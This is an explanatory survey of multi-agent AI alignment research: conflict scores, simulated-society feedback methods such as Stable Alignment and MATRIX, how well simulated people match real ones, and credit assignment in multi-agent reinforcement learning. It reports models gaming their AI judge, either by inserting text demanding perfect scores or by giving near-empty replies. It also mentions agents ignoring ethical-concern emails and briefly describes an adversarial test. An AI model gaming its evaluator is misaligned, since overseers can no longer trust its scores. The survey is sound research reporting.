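
In the first case, a customer, a shop and the shop's recommendation system mostly agree about groceries, and their conflict score is 0.09. They agree less about household goods, where the system pushes things the customer will later regret buying. The conflicts within the three pairs are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, which become 0.32, 0.70 and 0.25 after weighting and average 0.42. The overall score for the two areas is 0.26. A single label of "aligned" or "misaligned" would hide the difference between groceries and household goods.

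The second case is a driving simulation in which a pedestrian unexpectedly appears in front of an autonomous vehicle. Kierans and colleagues took the vehicle's weights from the simulator's penalties and estimated the pedestrian's weights. The last column shows the result of their formula for a population that is half vehicles and half pedestrians, with the two groups in complete conflict.

| Goal | Vehicle's weight | Pedestrian's weight | Score |
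|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| Avoid hitting a vehicle | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Avoid hitting an object | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Obey red lights | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Obey stop signs | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Avoid blocking the route | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Keep a suitable speed | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Give way when required | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

In Kierans and colleagues' simulations of 1,000 agents, misalignment was highest when the two groups were about equal in size, but even then the overall score was only about 0.11. They attribute this to the many areas with low weights. The average hides the most important disagreement, which is over hitting a pedestrian and has a score more than three times as high. Kierans and colleagues also assume the amount of conflict. Both sides want to avoid a collision, and the paper supposes that they may disagree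 about how to do it.

The formula also counts indifference as alignment. If the vehicle were indifferent to hitting pedestrians, its weight for that area would be 0, and so would the score. The score can help locate disagreements between agents that both care about something, but it doesn't detect the danger to a pedestrian from a vehicle that is indifferent to hitting her.

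## Can simulated societies supply the feedback?

The comparisons used in RLHF record which answer a person preferred but not why. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to get rid of a noisy neighbour, and it suggests reporting him to the police for something he didn't do. On a scale from 1 to 7, the tenant rates this answer 6 and the neighbour rates it 1. A second answer vaguely advises the tenant to consider her options, and they rate it 4 and 3. Both answers average 3.5, but the first needs to be changed so that it doesn't harm the neighbour, while the second needs to be more specific.

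More detailed feedback, often called granular feedback, can distinguish the two. Separate ratings show that the first answer helps one party and harms the other. A written reason shows that the problem with it is that it involves lying to the police. A revision gives the chatbot a better answer, such as a suggestion to keep a diary of the noise and ask the landlord to mediate. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes several methods that train language models on written comments without first turning them into numbers.

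Paying people to write all this feedback is expensive. People also find it harder to judge a model's answers as the model gets better, according to Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*. Their survey lists social interaction among the sources that could replace some human feedback. A simulated society, a set of language-model agents that play people and react to one another, can produce thousands of ratings, reasons and revisions. This feedback is useful only if it resembles what real people would say.

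### A hundred agents on a grid

The approach goes back to Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*. They built Sandbox, a simulated society of 100 agents on a 10×10 grid, and used its conversations for a training method called Stable Alignment. They call a model "socially aligned" if it behaves according to society's established values.

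They ran three such societies, each on a different OpenAI model, and put 9,662 contested or risky questions to them. One question asks how to steal from a cash register without getting caught. An agent deals with each question in four steps:

1. It looks up its answer to the most similar question it has had before, and drafts a new answer consistent with that one.
2. It sends the draft to some of the agents near it. They rate from 1 to 7 how well the draft fits "shared social values" and how much they would like to keep talking to its author, and they explain both ratings.
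3. It revises the draft in the light of their comments.
4. It stores the revised answer in its memory, where it will constrain later answers.

Separate observer agents, which have no memory, rate the answer before and after the revision. The simulation stops when the society's average rating for values, multiplied by its average rating for conversation, no longer rises. The conversation rating presumably discourages flat refusals, which Liu and colleagues dislike in other chatbots.

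The conversations produced 169,000 training samples. Liu and colleagues used them to train LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, starting from a version that could already follow instructions. They kept LLaMA itself out of the society so that it wouldn't learn from its own output. The training has three stages:

- **Imitation.** The model sees several answers to one question and learns to give the one with the highest rating.
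- **Self-criticism.** The model sees a question with a good or bad answer and learns to write the feedback that the agents gave.
- **Realignment.** The model sees a question with a bad answer already attached, and learns to write both the feedback and a better answer.

### The loss function

The first and third stages share a loss function, a number that training tries to make as small as possible. It starts from the ordinary loss L for each answer, which is low when the model is likely to give that answer. Let r be an answer's rating. For each answer rated below the best one, there is a penalty:

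Penalty = max(0, L_best − L_low + (r_best − r_low) × M)

Total loss = L_best + λ × (sum of the penalties)

M sets how much the losses of two answers must differ for each point of difference in their ratings, and λ sets how much weight the penalties get. Liu and colleagues recommend a λ of 0.2. Suppose M is also 0.2, the best answer has a rating of 7 and a loss of 1.0, and a worse answer has a rating of 3 and a loss of 1.5. The required gap is (7 − 3) × 0.2 = 0.8, but the actual gap is 0.5. The penalty is therefore 0.3, and the total loss is 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 1.06.

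Training can reduce this total by making the good answer more likely or the bad one less likely. The penalty disappears once the bad answer's loss reaches 1.8. If the second answer had been rated 6, the required gap would have been only 0.2, and there would have been no penalty. The method therefore requires the largest gap for the answers that the society rated lowest. Liu and colleagues found that too large a λ, or too many bad answers at once, lowered the model's ratings and made its text less fluent.

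Each answer has only one rating by the time it enters this formula. Training uses the written reasons and the revisions but not any disagreement between the agents, so the problem of whose wishes count remains.

### Results and the adversarial test

Liu and colleagues paid people to rate the trained model's answers from 1 to 10. The ordinary test has 200 questions, and the adversarial test adds a harmful answer to the end of each one to see whether the model will go along with it. The table compares Stable Alignment with some of the other methods. DPO trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model, and RRHF trains it to rank several answers in the right order.

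| Method | Ordinary test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 4.34 | 3.28 |
| RLHF | 5.69 | 5.22 |
| DPO | 6.54 | 5.83 |
| RRHF | 6.40 | 6.24 |
| Stable Alignment, imitation only | 6.43 | 6.27 |
| Stable Alignment without realignment | 6.56 | 6.59 |
| Stable Alignment, all three stages | 7.35 | 8.23 |
| ChatGPT, for reference | 7.72 | 8.43 |

The full Stable Alignment method beats every other method tested for training LLaMA, by about 2 points on the adversarial test. But most of that lead comes from the realignment stage. Without it, Stable Alignment is level with DPO on the ordinary test and only 0.35 points ahead of RRHF on the adversarial one.

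Realignment also closely resembles the adversarial test. In both, the model reads a question with a bad answer attached and has to produce a good one. The model had practised this format many times, so its score of 8.23 mainly shows that it resists this particular attack. An attacker could instead hide a request in a story or spread it over several messages. Liu and colleagues show the model refusing three differently worded requests for help robbing a bank, which is encouraging but limited evidence.

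The trained model and ChatGPT both scored higher under attack than on ordinary questions, which is also odd. Perhaps the attached answer makes it obvious that a request is harmful, which would help any model that has learned to refuse such requests. Realignment did teach LLaMA something more general, since it raised its score on ordinary questions by 0.79 and its score on a test of truthfulness from 0.47 to 0.53.

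A separate group of 206 people in the United States rated several models from 1 to 7. They gave Stable Alignment 5.52 for harmlessness and ChatGPT 5.69, not a significant difference. They found Stable Alignment more engaging than ChatGPT, at 4.68 against 4.15, perhaps because it rarely began an answer by saying it was an AI language model.

### How much does the society add?

Liu and colleagues also trained LLaMA on data from a simulation with a single agent, which had no other agents to learn from. This model scored 7.22 on the ordinary test, against 7.35 with the full society. The instruction-following model they started from had scored 5.49, so the single-agent data produced about 93% of the improvement achieved with the full society.

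The society made more difference on a test of prompts that tend to draw out toxic replies. The starting model scored 10.6, where higher is better. Training on one agent's data raised the score to 11.5, and training on the society's data raised it to 13.7. So peer feedback probably helps, but on ordinary questions most of the benefit seems to come from copying a stronger model.

Models that are already good also have less to gain. Stable Alignment raised LLaMA's ordinary score by about 3 points, but it raised the larger of two Google models, PaLM 2 L, only from 7.33 to 7.55. Current models have had far more safety training than LLaMA 7B, so they might gain even less.

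The instructions to the agents help explain why one agent does nearly as well as a hundred. Each agent gets a number, but no occupation, age or religion. Apart from their memories, the hundred agents in a society are copies of one model. Liu and colleagues also instruct the agents that answers should be harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful. They hope that social norms will emerge from the discussions, but these instructions already supply the main ones. The society mostly adds practice in applying those norms to thousands of awkward questions.

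### One model plays everyone

*Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (Pang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduces MATRIX, a method in which one language model plays everyone its own answer might affect, so the cast depends on the question. A monopolylogue is a play in which one actor performs all the parts.

In the noisy neighbour example, the model would first draft an answer, perhaps the one about the false police report. It would then invent the people and objects involved, such as the tenant, the neighbour, a police officer and a telephone. The tenant carries out the advice step by step, and the others react. The same model acts as a moderator that rejects impossible actions, decides who can see what, and notes any harm. The model then reads a summary of the consequences, criticises its draft and writes a better one. Each simulation has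 at most 4 roles and 12 interactions.

Simulating a scene before every answer is slow, so Pang and colleagues trained the model on the revised answers until it could give similar ones without the simulation. To compare it with other methods, they had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to 100 questions from each of four collections. On the collection that Liu and colleagues had drawn their questions from, GPT-4 preferred MATRIX to Stable Alignment 80% of the time and Stable Alignment 4% of the time, and the rest were ties. On the other three, MATRIX won 73% to 80% of the time. On one set of harmful requests, MATRIX beat RLCD, another recent method, by only 44% to 41%.

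In another comparison, 35 volunteers preferred a MATRIX-trained model's answers to harmful requests over GPT-4's. That is impressive for a model with only 13 billion parameters, but it is weak evidence of how well the model answers ordinary questions.

Pang and colleagues also prove that their method does at least as well as one that applies the same fixed critique to every answer, such as a general request to remove anything harmful. The condition is:

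√ξ < 1 − √(1 − e^−λ)

In this formula, ξ is the fixed critique's success rate on the question where it works best, and λ is small when the simulated critiques are consistently useful. If λ is 0.1, ξ has to be below about 48%. Pang and colleagues think this condition is fairly easy to meet, but a fixed critique may do much better than 48% on an easy question. The proof also assumes that all the simulated critiques together work at least as well as any one of them.

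They think the simulation activates knowledge of social norms that the model already has, and they don't claim that it discovers new values. If this is right, which is plausible, the simulation is limited by what the model already knows. If the model predicts the neighbour's feelings poorly, so will the character it plays, and no one else is there to correct the mistake.

Another problem is that training a model to be a safe assistant can make it worse at simulating the people whose reactions it uses to revise its answers. In one of their experiments, they trained a version of the model only on harmless answers, and it beat the original model 89.3% of the time. But when they used this version to run further simulations and revise its answers, its win rate fell to 21.4%, because it could no longer simulate people well enough to benefit. Adding helpful answers and records of simulations to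 the training data raised the figure to 95.6%.

### Training on social goals

Liu's and Pang's models learn to give one good answer to one question. In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) train a model on whole conversations between two agents, who play characters with private goals. In one scene, Sam wants to persuade Mia to join a trip after she has already said no. Each agent can speak, make a gesture, take a physical action or leave.

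GPT-4 wrote the scenes and rated from 0 to 10 how well each character achieved its goal. The model, Mistral 7B, first learned from the best conversations between two GPT-4 agents, then from the best of its own. GPT-4 also rated six other qualities, such as whether the characters kept secrets and maintained their relationship, but only the goal ratings were used to select conversations for training.

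Wang and colleagues tested the model in conversation with GPT-3.5. The table shows how well the model achieved its goals in 14 hard scenes, as rated by GPT-4 and by people.

| Model | GPT-4's rating | People's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Mistral 7B | 5.71 | 4.29 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 |

GPT-4 rated the small model almost as high as GPT-4 itself, but people rated it nearly a full point lower than GPT-4. GPT-4 gave both models higher ratings than people did, and the gap was larger for the model trained on GPT-4's ratings. Wang and colleagues found that this gap grew during training. The model had partly learned to score well with GPT-4 in particular, and using GPT-4 for both training and testing would have hidden this. MATRIX doesn't train on GPT-4's ratings, so GPT-4's ratings of it may be fairer.

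A high goal score doesn't make an agent socially aligned either. Sam scores well if Mia gives in, whether or not the trip is good for her. In one test scene, a character wants to injure somebody. Played by the original model, the character said it would go ahead in all nine conversations. Played by the fully trained model, it did so in four. But a version trained only on GPT-4's conversations still went ahead in all nine, and used about twice as many toxic words as the original model. Wang and colleagues were surprised that full training made the model safer, and one scene can't show whether it would do so elsewhere.

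### What came after

Later research has improved the characters' realism more than their advice. In *OdysSim*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model called OSIM to behave as people do. They started with 21.4 million interactions from 62 public collections, including online discussions, film dialogue and psychology experiments. They then trained separate models on 23 tasks and combined what these models had learned in one model with 8 billion parameters.

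On the hard SOTOPIA scenes, now scored out of 100, OSIM gets 49.2, compared with 32.4 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 31.7 for the best earlier model built to simulate people. The same AI judge scored OSIM in both training and testing, so the problem Wang and colleagues found could arise again. That problem probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, because OSIM already scored 45.6 before it was trained on the judge's scores.

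For tasks with an AI judge, Zhou and colleagues use written feedback to help a model produce better answers, which it then learns from. The model answers a question several times, and the judge gives each answer a score and a critique. The model then answers again with the critique in view. Training reinforces the answers that score above the average for the whole group. Suppose two first attempts score 3 and 4, and two attempts made with a critique score 6 and 7. The average is 5, so the model becomes more likely to give answers like the last two, even when no critique is available.

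The models also learned to exploit the judge. In the SOTOPIA scenes, 20% to 25% of the outputs contained text aimed at the judge, such as a claim that the relationship score should be perfect. On another task, the judge took off points for mistakes, so the model gave replies like "I'm fine", which contain almost nothing to get wrong. Zhou and colleagues nearly eliminated the first problem by detecting and penalising such text, and fixed the second by changing how the judge scored. Both problems were easy to see in the transcripts, but subtler ways of exploiting the judge would be harder to catch.

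*LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) describes a smaller system with four components. One checks simulated answers, one explains what is wrong, one rewrites the weak answers and one trains the model on the results. The paper reports gains of 3.0% to 3.7% for two very small models after four rounds, again according to an AI judge.

None of OSIM's 23 tasks tests whether a model gives socially responsible advice, so its results don't replace those of Stable Alignment or MATRIX. OSIM might be better at playing a person in a simulation, but that doesn't mean it would give better advice. Real people can be rude, prejudiced or wrong, so a realistic simulation has to include such behaviour. A developer who wants to teach a model good conduct must still decide which of the simulated people's reactions it should learn from.

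### How closely do simulated people match real ones?

Feedback from a simulated society can stand in for public opinion only if the agents' opinions roughly match the public's. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* using the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their beliefs. They gave 35 language models a description of a group, including its country, age range, education and religiosity, and compared the models' predictions of the group's answers with the real ones.

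They measured the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction. The lowest average mismatch any model achieved ranged from 0.23 for India to 0.48 for Myanmar. For comparison, a model that predicts an even split on a yes-or-no question has a mismatch of about 0.23 if people really divide 83 to 17, and about 0.48 if they nearly agree, dividing 94 to 6.

Larger models should do better. Ziems and colleagues estimate from the trend among smaller models that the mismatch for Myanmar could approach zero with about 83 times as much computing power. This assumes that the mismatch keeps falling by 0.25 for every tenfold increase in computing power. It would keep shrinking but never reach zero under the power law given elsewhere in the paper. Ziems and colleagues warn against treating such estimates as precise forecasts.

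The improvement is also uneven. Differences in general ability explain 60% of the variation in how well models simulate Canadians, but only 6% for Pakistanis. The link is stronger for countries whose large cities appear often in the web text used for training. Switching to a more capable model may therefore greatly improve the simulation of some people and hardly improve it for others. Liu and colleagues similarly worried that their own simulated society might mainly reflect mainstream judgements.

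Ziems and colleagues also tested whether models can predict people's choices in psychology experiments. For at least a third of these tasks, including some about risky choices, they don't expect scale alone to fix the models' predictions. They then trained models of different sizes on data from the experiments. On four of the five tasks with the weakest trends, the larger models still did not do statistically significantly better than the smaller ones.

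These results come from multiple-choice questions put to one simulated person at a time, so they don't show how accurate a simulated discussion would be. The models were also base models, which haven't had the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Earlier research suggests that this training narrows the range of opinions a model expresses. All the agents in Sandbox had received at least some of this training, so they may have disagreed less than Ziems and colleagues' figures suggest.

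OdysSim gives a more hopeful result for conversations. Zhou and colleagues compared simulated customers with real people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. On a measure of how customers react to what the service agent does, customers simulated by OSIM scored 93.2 and real people scored 93.5. Some leading chatbots were among the least realistic customers, apparently because they were too agreeable. But reacting to a delayed refund is very different from judging a contested moral question. Zhou and colleagues also warn that their data over-represents English-language sources and Western cultures, and that OSIM should not be treated as a representative sample of people.

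Opinions also change. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Stable Alignment assumes fixed norms, and suggest giving the agents a search engine to keep up with changes. Without one, the simulated society keeps the norms in its models' training data. A simulation is unlikely to work out the changes by itself. Ziems and colleagues gave models Americans' survey answers from 1986 to 2011 and asked them to predict the same people's answers in 2019. The best model was right 65% of the time. The researchers estimate that another 5 percentage points would take more than 1,000 times as much computing power, and that accuracy would level off at about 77%.

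### Whether the training helps a group

Even with a perfect simulation, the training would not fully match the problem of many AIs. In Stable Alignment and MATRIX, the society exists only while researchers are collecting data. The finished model answers questions alone, and raters judge one answer at a time. SOTOPIA-π tests its model in conversation, but with one partner that never changes, and it scores only the trained model's side.

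These methods can therefore teach one model social norms, or at least the norms its simulated critics apply. They don't show that several copies of the model would behave well together. The two heater shops' pricing assistants, for example, could do well on all these tests and still keep their prices high.

Researchers could test this with existing tools. They could fill all 100 cells of the grid with copies of the trained model, give them water to share or heaters to sell, and score the combined result against a standard set in advance. Running the same test with copies of the untrained model would show whether the social feedback had affected the group.

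## What goes wrong when several agents learn by reinforcement at once?

When a developer trains one model with Stable Alignment or SOTOPIA-π, nothing else in the model's environment is learning. But if several agents learn by reinforcement at once, each agent's environment changes as the others learn. The agents may then keep cycling through the same strategies in response to each other, or earn reward for work that another agent did. In a social dilemma, they usually learn to defect.

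### Markov games

The standard model of reinforcement learning with one agent is the Markov decision process. In each state of the world, the agent picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, which depends only on the old state, the action and chance. A Markov game extends this to several agents. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, define it by five things:

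- a set of states
- a set of available actions for each agent
- a reward function for each agent, r(s, a), where s is the state and a lists the actions of all the agents
- a transition rule, P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state
- a probability distribution over starting states

Maya and Owen's well becomes a Markov game if their AIs set the pumps every week instead of once a season. The state is the water level, and each AI can pump the agreed ration or as much as possible. Each AI's reward is its own farmer's profit for the week. Next week's water level depends on both pumps and on the rain. Each AI tries to maximise its expected total reward:

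J = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Here r₀ is this week's reward, r₁ is next week's, and so on. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a pound next week is worth 90p today.

If Maya had the well to herself, her AI could learn by experiment how much to pump at each water level, and what it learned would stay true. But when Owen's AI pumps too, the effect of pumping a given amount also depends on what his AI does. The best policy for Maya's AI therefore depends on which policy Owen's AI follows.

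### Learning from a partner that keeps changing

Owen's AI is also learning, so the policy that Maya's AI has to respond to keeps changing. Researchers call this non-stationarity. It can make agents fail even when they want exactly the same thing. For example, two warehouse robots each choose the left or the right aisle. A robot earns 1 if it has the aisle to itself and 0 if both choose the same one. At first, each robot goes left 80% of the time.

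1. Each robot tries both aisles. Going right earns 0.8 on average, because the other robot is usually on the left, and going left earns 0.2.
2. Each robot learns from this and starts going right every time.
3. The robots now block each other on the right and earn nothing. Their data were accurate, but described a partner that has since changed.
4. New data favour the left aisle, so both robots switch and block each other again.

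If only one robot had been learning, it would have moved to the right and earned 0.8 from then on. Real algorithms change policies gradually and with some randomness, so two robots would probably break the tie eventually. But an agent's old data become less useful as the other agents change, and an agent with many partners may have little recent data about any of them.

Proofs that single-agent methods work generally assume that the environment follows fixed rules, so they don't apply when other agents are learning too. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that single-agent methods often fail to find good policies in this setting.

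Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* that a team's expected reward never falls if the agents take turns learning while the others stay fixed, and if each update is small but brings a large enough improvement. They call the result idealised because practical training methods enforce the limit on update size only approximately. Taking turns is also slow, since each agent in a team of ten would spend nine-tenths of the training waiting.

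### Who earned the reward?

Agents on a team often receive one reward for the final result. *LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes credit assignment as turning that reward into a separate learning signal for each agent. The simplest method is to give every agent the full team reward.

Rewarding agents for the team's success allows free-riding, in which an agent earns reward from work that others did. *TRACER* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a proposer that answers questions and a reviewer that checks the answers. If the reviewer rejects a correct answer but the proposer keeps it, the team succeeds and the reviewer gets the same reward as if it had judged correctly. If the proposer always ignores the reviewer, nothing in the reward discourages bad reviews.

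Li, Liu and colleagues instead reward each role for its own task. The proposer gets +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the reviewer gets the same rewards for correct and wrong judgements. This works because a computer can check both the answers and the judgements. A plan, or a question that one agent asks another, would be much harder to mark as right or wrong.

Final results are also a noisy measure of how well each agent played. Yu and Li (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained agents for games in which players with hidden roles talk and vote. The agents did not reliably improve when the reward depended only on who won. A player may work out everyone's role and still lose because a teammate revealed too much. The agents improved when Yu and Li added signals for how well each agent read and influenced the other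 players.

### Removing one agent

Counterfactual credit compares the team's result with the result it would have had without a given agent:

Credit for agent i = R − (R without agent i)

Li, Tian and colleagues test this on teams of two language models that solve maths problems. A Thinker writes reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. To work out how much credit the Thinker deserves, the researchers also have the Solver answer the question alone. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, there are four cases, because the Solver can be right or wrong with the reasoning and right or wrong without it.

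| With the Thinker | Solver alone | Shared reward | Thinker's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, a shared reward lets the Thinker free-ride, while counterfactual credit gives it nothing. In the third row, counterfactual credit penalises the Thinker for misleading a Solver that would otherwise have got the answer right. The Solver's credit can't be computed the same way, because removing the Solver would leave no answer. Its reward signal instead combines the team's result with the result it gets working alone.

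Li, Tian and colleagues also prove that subtracting the Solver's solo result doesn't change the average direction of the Thinker's training, as long as that result doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. With unlimited data, the Thinker would therefore learn the same thing from a shared reward. In practice, noise from the Solver makes the Thinker's effect on a shared reward hard to detect, and counterfactual credit reduces that noise only if the solo result predicts the team's result well enough.

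This may be why the measured gains are modest. With the standard training method, counterfactual credit beat a shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons across four models and several sets of problems. On the main test, MATH500, the gains were 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. On a smaller set of competition problems, one model improved from 42.5% to 52.5% and another fell from 57.5% to 45%. With a different training method, counterfactual credit did better in four of ten comparisons, tied in three and did worse in three. Every figure comes from a single training run, and counterfactual credit used more computation, so differences of a point or two may mean little.

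The Thinkers did learn to contribute something. When the researchers removed the Thinker from three trained teams, accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.6 points.

The same researchers tried a method that uses fewer resources. The agents score themselves and each other, and these scores slightly adjust a reward of +1 or −1 for the final answer. The researchers kept the adjustment small because the scores may be noisy and an agent might learn to exploit them.

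### Shapley values

Assigning credit by removing one agent at a time can give odd results when agents duplicate or depend on each other. If two agents can each solve a problem alone, both get zero credit, because the problem still gets solved when either one is removed. If the problem needs both agents, removing either one causes failure, so each gets full credit for the same success.

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, avoids this by measuring what an agent adds to every possible group of its teammates:

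φᵢ = sum over groups S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of agents, |S| is the size of the group and v is the score a group would get. The fraction makes the sum an average over all the orders in which the agents could join the team. In both examples above, each agent gets ½, and the credits add up to the team's score of 1.

Testing every possible group of agents requires many attempts at the task, and language-model agents can take a long time over each one. A team of n agents contains 2ⁿ groups, counting the empty one, so a team of ten has 1,024 and a team of twenty has more than a million. Li, Tian and colleagues therefore chose to remove one agent at a time, though they accept that this method can be biased when the agents' contributions depend strongly on each other.

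### One average for different jobs

A team can have another problem even when nobody is free-riding. Many developers train language models with a method called GRPO, in which the model attempts the same question several times and each attempt gets an advantage:

Advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Researchers usually calculate a team's advantages from one average for all the agents. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dr. MAS* that this suits some agents badly, because they don't all act in the same attempts. A searcher called only when the team is stuck will have more failures among its attempts than the other agents, however well it searches.

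In an extreme example, a planner acts in two attempts that earn rewards of 0.9 and 1.0, and a searcher acts in two others that earn 0.1 and 0.2. The four rewards have an average of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.40.

| Action | Reward | Advantage, normalised together | Advantage, normalised per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's worse action | 0.9 | +0.87 | −1 |
| Planner's better action | 1.0 | +1.12 | +1 |
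| Searcher's worse action | 0.1 | −1.12 | −1 |
| Searcher's better action | 0.2 | −0.87 | +1 |

With one average for both agents, training encourages everything the planner did and discourages everything the searcher did. About 98% of the variation in rewards comes from which agent was acting, and less than 2% from which action was better. Over many attempts the errors would largely cancel, because discouraging all of the searcher's actions equally doesn't change which ones it tends to choose. But a single training step uses too few attempts for them to cancel.

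The updates can also become too large. Feng and colleagues show that the average squared size of an agent's update grows roughly in proportion to:

[σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²] / σ²

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for the whole group, and μₖ and σₖ are those for the attempts in which agent k acted. Suppose nine of ten attempts succeed, and the searcher acts only in the failure and one of the successes. The group's average is 0.9 and its variance is 0.09, while the searcher's are 0.5 and 0.25. The result is (0.25 + 0.16) / 0.09, or about 4.6. If each agent uses its own average and standard deviation, the result is always 1.

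Feng and colleagues tested this remedy on a two-agent team for maths and a three-agent team for questions that require searching. The agents either shared one set of weights or had separate ones. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Task and model | Weights | One average | Average per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3 4B | Shared | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| Maths, Qwen3 4B | Separate | 57.5 | 61.1 |
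| Maths, Qwen3 8B | Shared | 57.8 | 62.3 |
| Maths, Qwen3 8B | Separate | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5 3B | Shared | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5 3B | Separate | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, Qwen2.5 7B | Shared | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| Search, Qwen2.5 7B | Separate | 28.0 | 43.8 |

The paper's headline gains of 5.6% for maths and 15.2% for search are relative. In percentage points, they are about 3.2 and 5.3. Most of the search gain comes from the last row, and without it the average gain is about 1.8 points. In that row's setup, ordinary training had led the team to stop calling the search agent. A 7B model trained alone scored 42.1, so the remedy took the team from much worse than a single agent to slightly better.

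Feng and colleagues also tested each half of the fix separately in that setup. Giving each agent its own average raised the score from 28.0 to 39.1, and giving each its own standard deviation instead raised it to 42.9. The large swings in update size therefore seem to have hurt the score more than the shifted average did.

This remedy doesn't address free-riding, because every agent that acts in a successful attempt still gets the same reward. Feng and colleagues list credit assignment among the problems they haven't solved.

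### Comparing the costs

| Method | Signal for agent i | Extra runs per attempt in a team of ten | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average per agent | (R − μᵢ) / σᵢ | None | Doesn't separate one agent's work from another's |
| Counterfactual credit | R − (R without i) | 10 | Misjudges agents that duplicate or depend on each other |
| Shapley value | Average contribution to every group | 1,022 | Cost doubles with each new agent |

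A developer can combine the first method with either of the others, since it only changes the scale of whatever signal each agent gets.

Yao and colleagues have a language model read the record of each attempt and write an assessment of how each agent helped or hurt. Separate calls to a language model then use these assessments to rewrite each agent's instructions, without changing any model's weights. In a game where a row of pistons has to push a ball, the method beat the best alternative by 3.7 points with 10 pistons and by 8.6 with 20. This fits the idea that assigning credit matters more in larger teams, although the published results give only averages. The method also relies on the model's judgment of who helped, which may be wrong.

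Real teams can be far larger. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) cites a report by the company Moonshot that its Kimi K2.6 system can run up to 300 sub-agents over 4,000 steps. The survey organises research around the orchestration trace, a record of which agents started others, what messages they exchanged, which tools they used and when they stopped. A complete trace would let a developer assign credit to much smaller pieces of work than an agent's whole contribution.

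Of the 84 works Zhang collected, 23 assign credit or a similar signal to agents, 10 to roles, 8 to the agent that directs the others, 5 to turns in a conversation and 2 to single messages. Only one of those last two estimates what would have happened without the message. Zhang also found no method that teaches a team when to stop working. The collection is hand-picked, so the counts don't measure the whole field.

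The gap matters for the consultancy teams described earlier, where agents ignored emails raising ethical concerns. An objection is often one message among hundreds. A team reward would have to reflect both that the final plan was worse and that this email could have improved it, and few existing methods are designed to do that.

### Why independent learners defect

The farmers' AIs still learn to do badly even though each has its own reward. In the earlier game, each farmer makes 3 if both AIs cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, its farmer makes 4. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other AI does, so each round of learning makes both AIs defect more often.

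Repeated play could change this. An agent following tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's last move. With γ at 0.9, an agent that always cooperates with a tit-for-tat agent earns 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which adds up to 30. An agent that always defects earns 4 once and then 1 each round, which adds up to only 13 after discounting.

But agents that start with random policies don't reciprocate. The next move by Owen's AI hardly depends on the last move by Maya's AI, so defecting barely lowers the later reward for Maya's AI. Both agents learn to defect before either learns to reward cooperation. Once both always defect, neither gains by changing its policy alone, so both keep defecting.

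In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), Foerster, Chen and colleagues ran this experiment 50 times with simple agents. Their game has the same structure as the farmers' but uses negative payoffs, which *LOQA* (2024) lists as −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. Agents that learned independently ended up defecting and averaged about −2 a round.

### Taking the other's learning into account

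Foerster and colleagues proposed a method called LOLA, in which an agent allows for the fact that the other agent is about to learn. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and V₁ the total reward the first agent expects. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent adjusts θ₁ to raise:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

Here Δθ₂ is the change the second agent will make in its next learning step. It depends on θ₁ because the second agent learns from how the first one plays. A LOLA agent can therefore look for a way of playing that would teach the other to cooperate. Two LOLA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat.

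LOLA needs access to the other agent's policy or a model of it, as *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains. It also assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA. According to *COLA* (2022), LOLA agents behave "arrogantly", since each expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. The computation required also grows with the square of the number of parameters, so Piche and colleagues consider LOLA impractical for language models.

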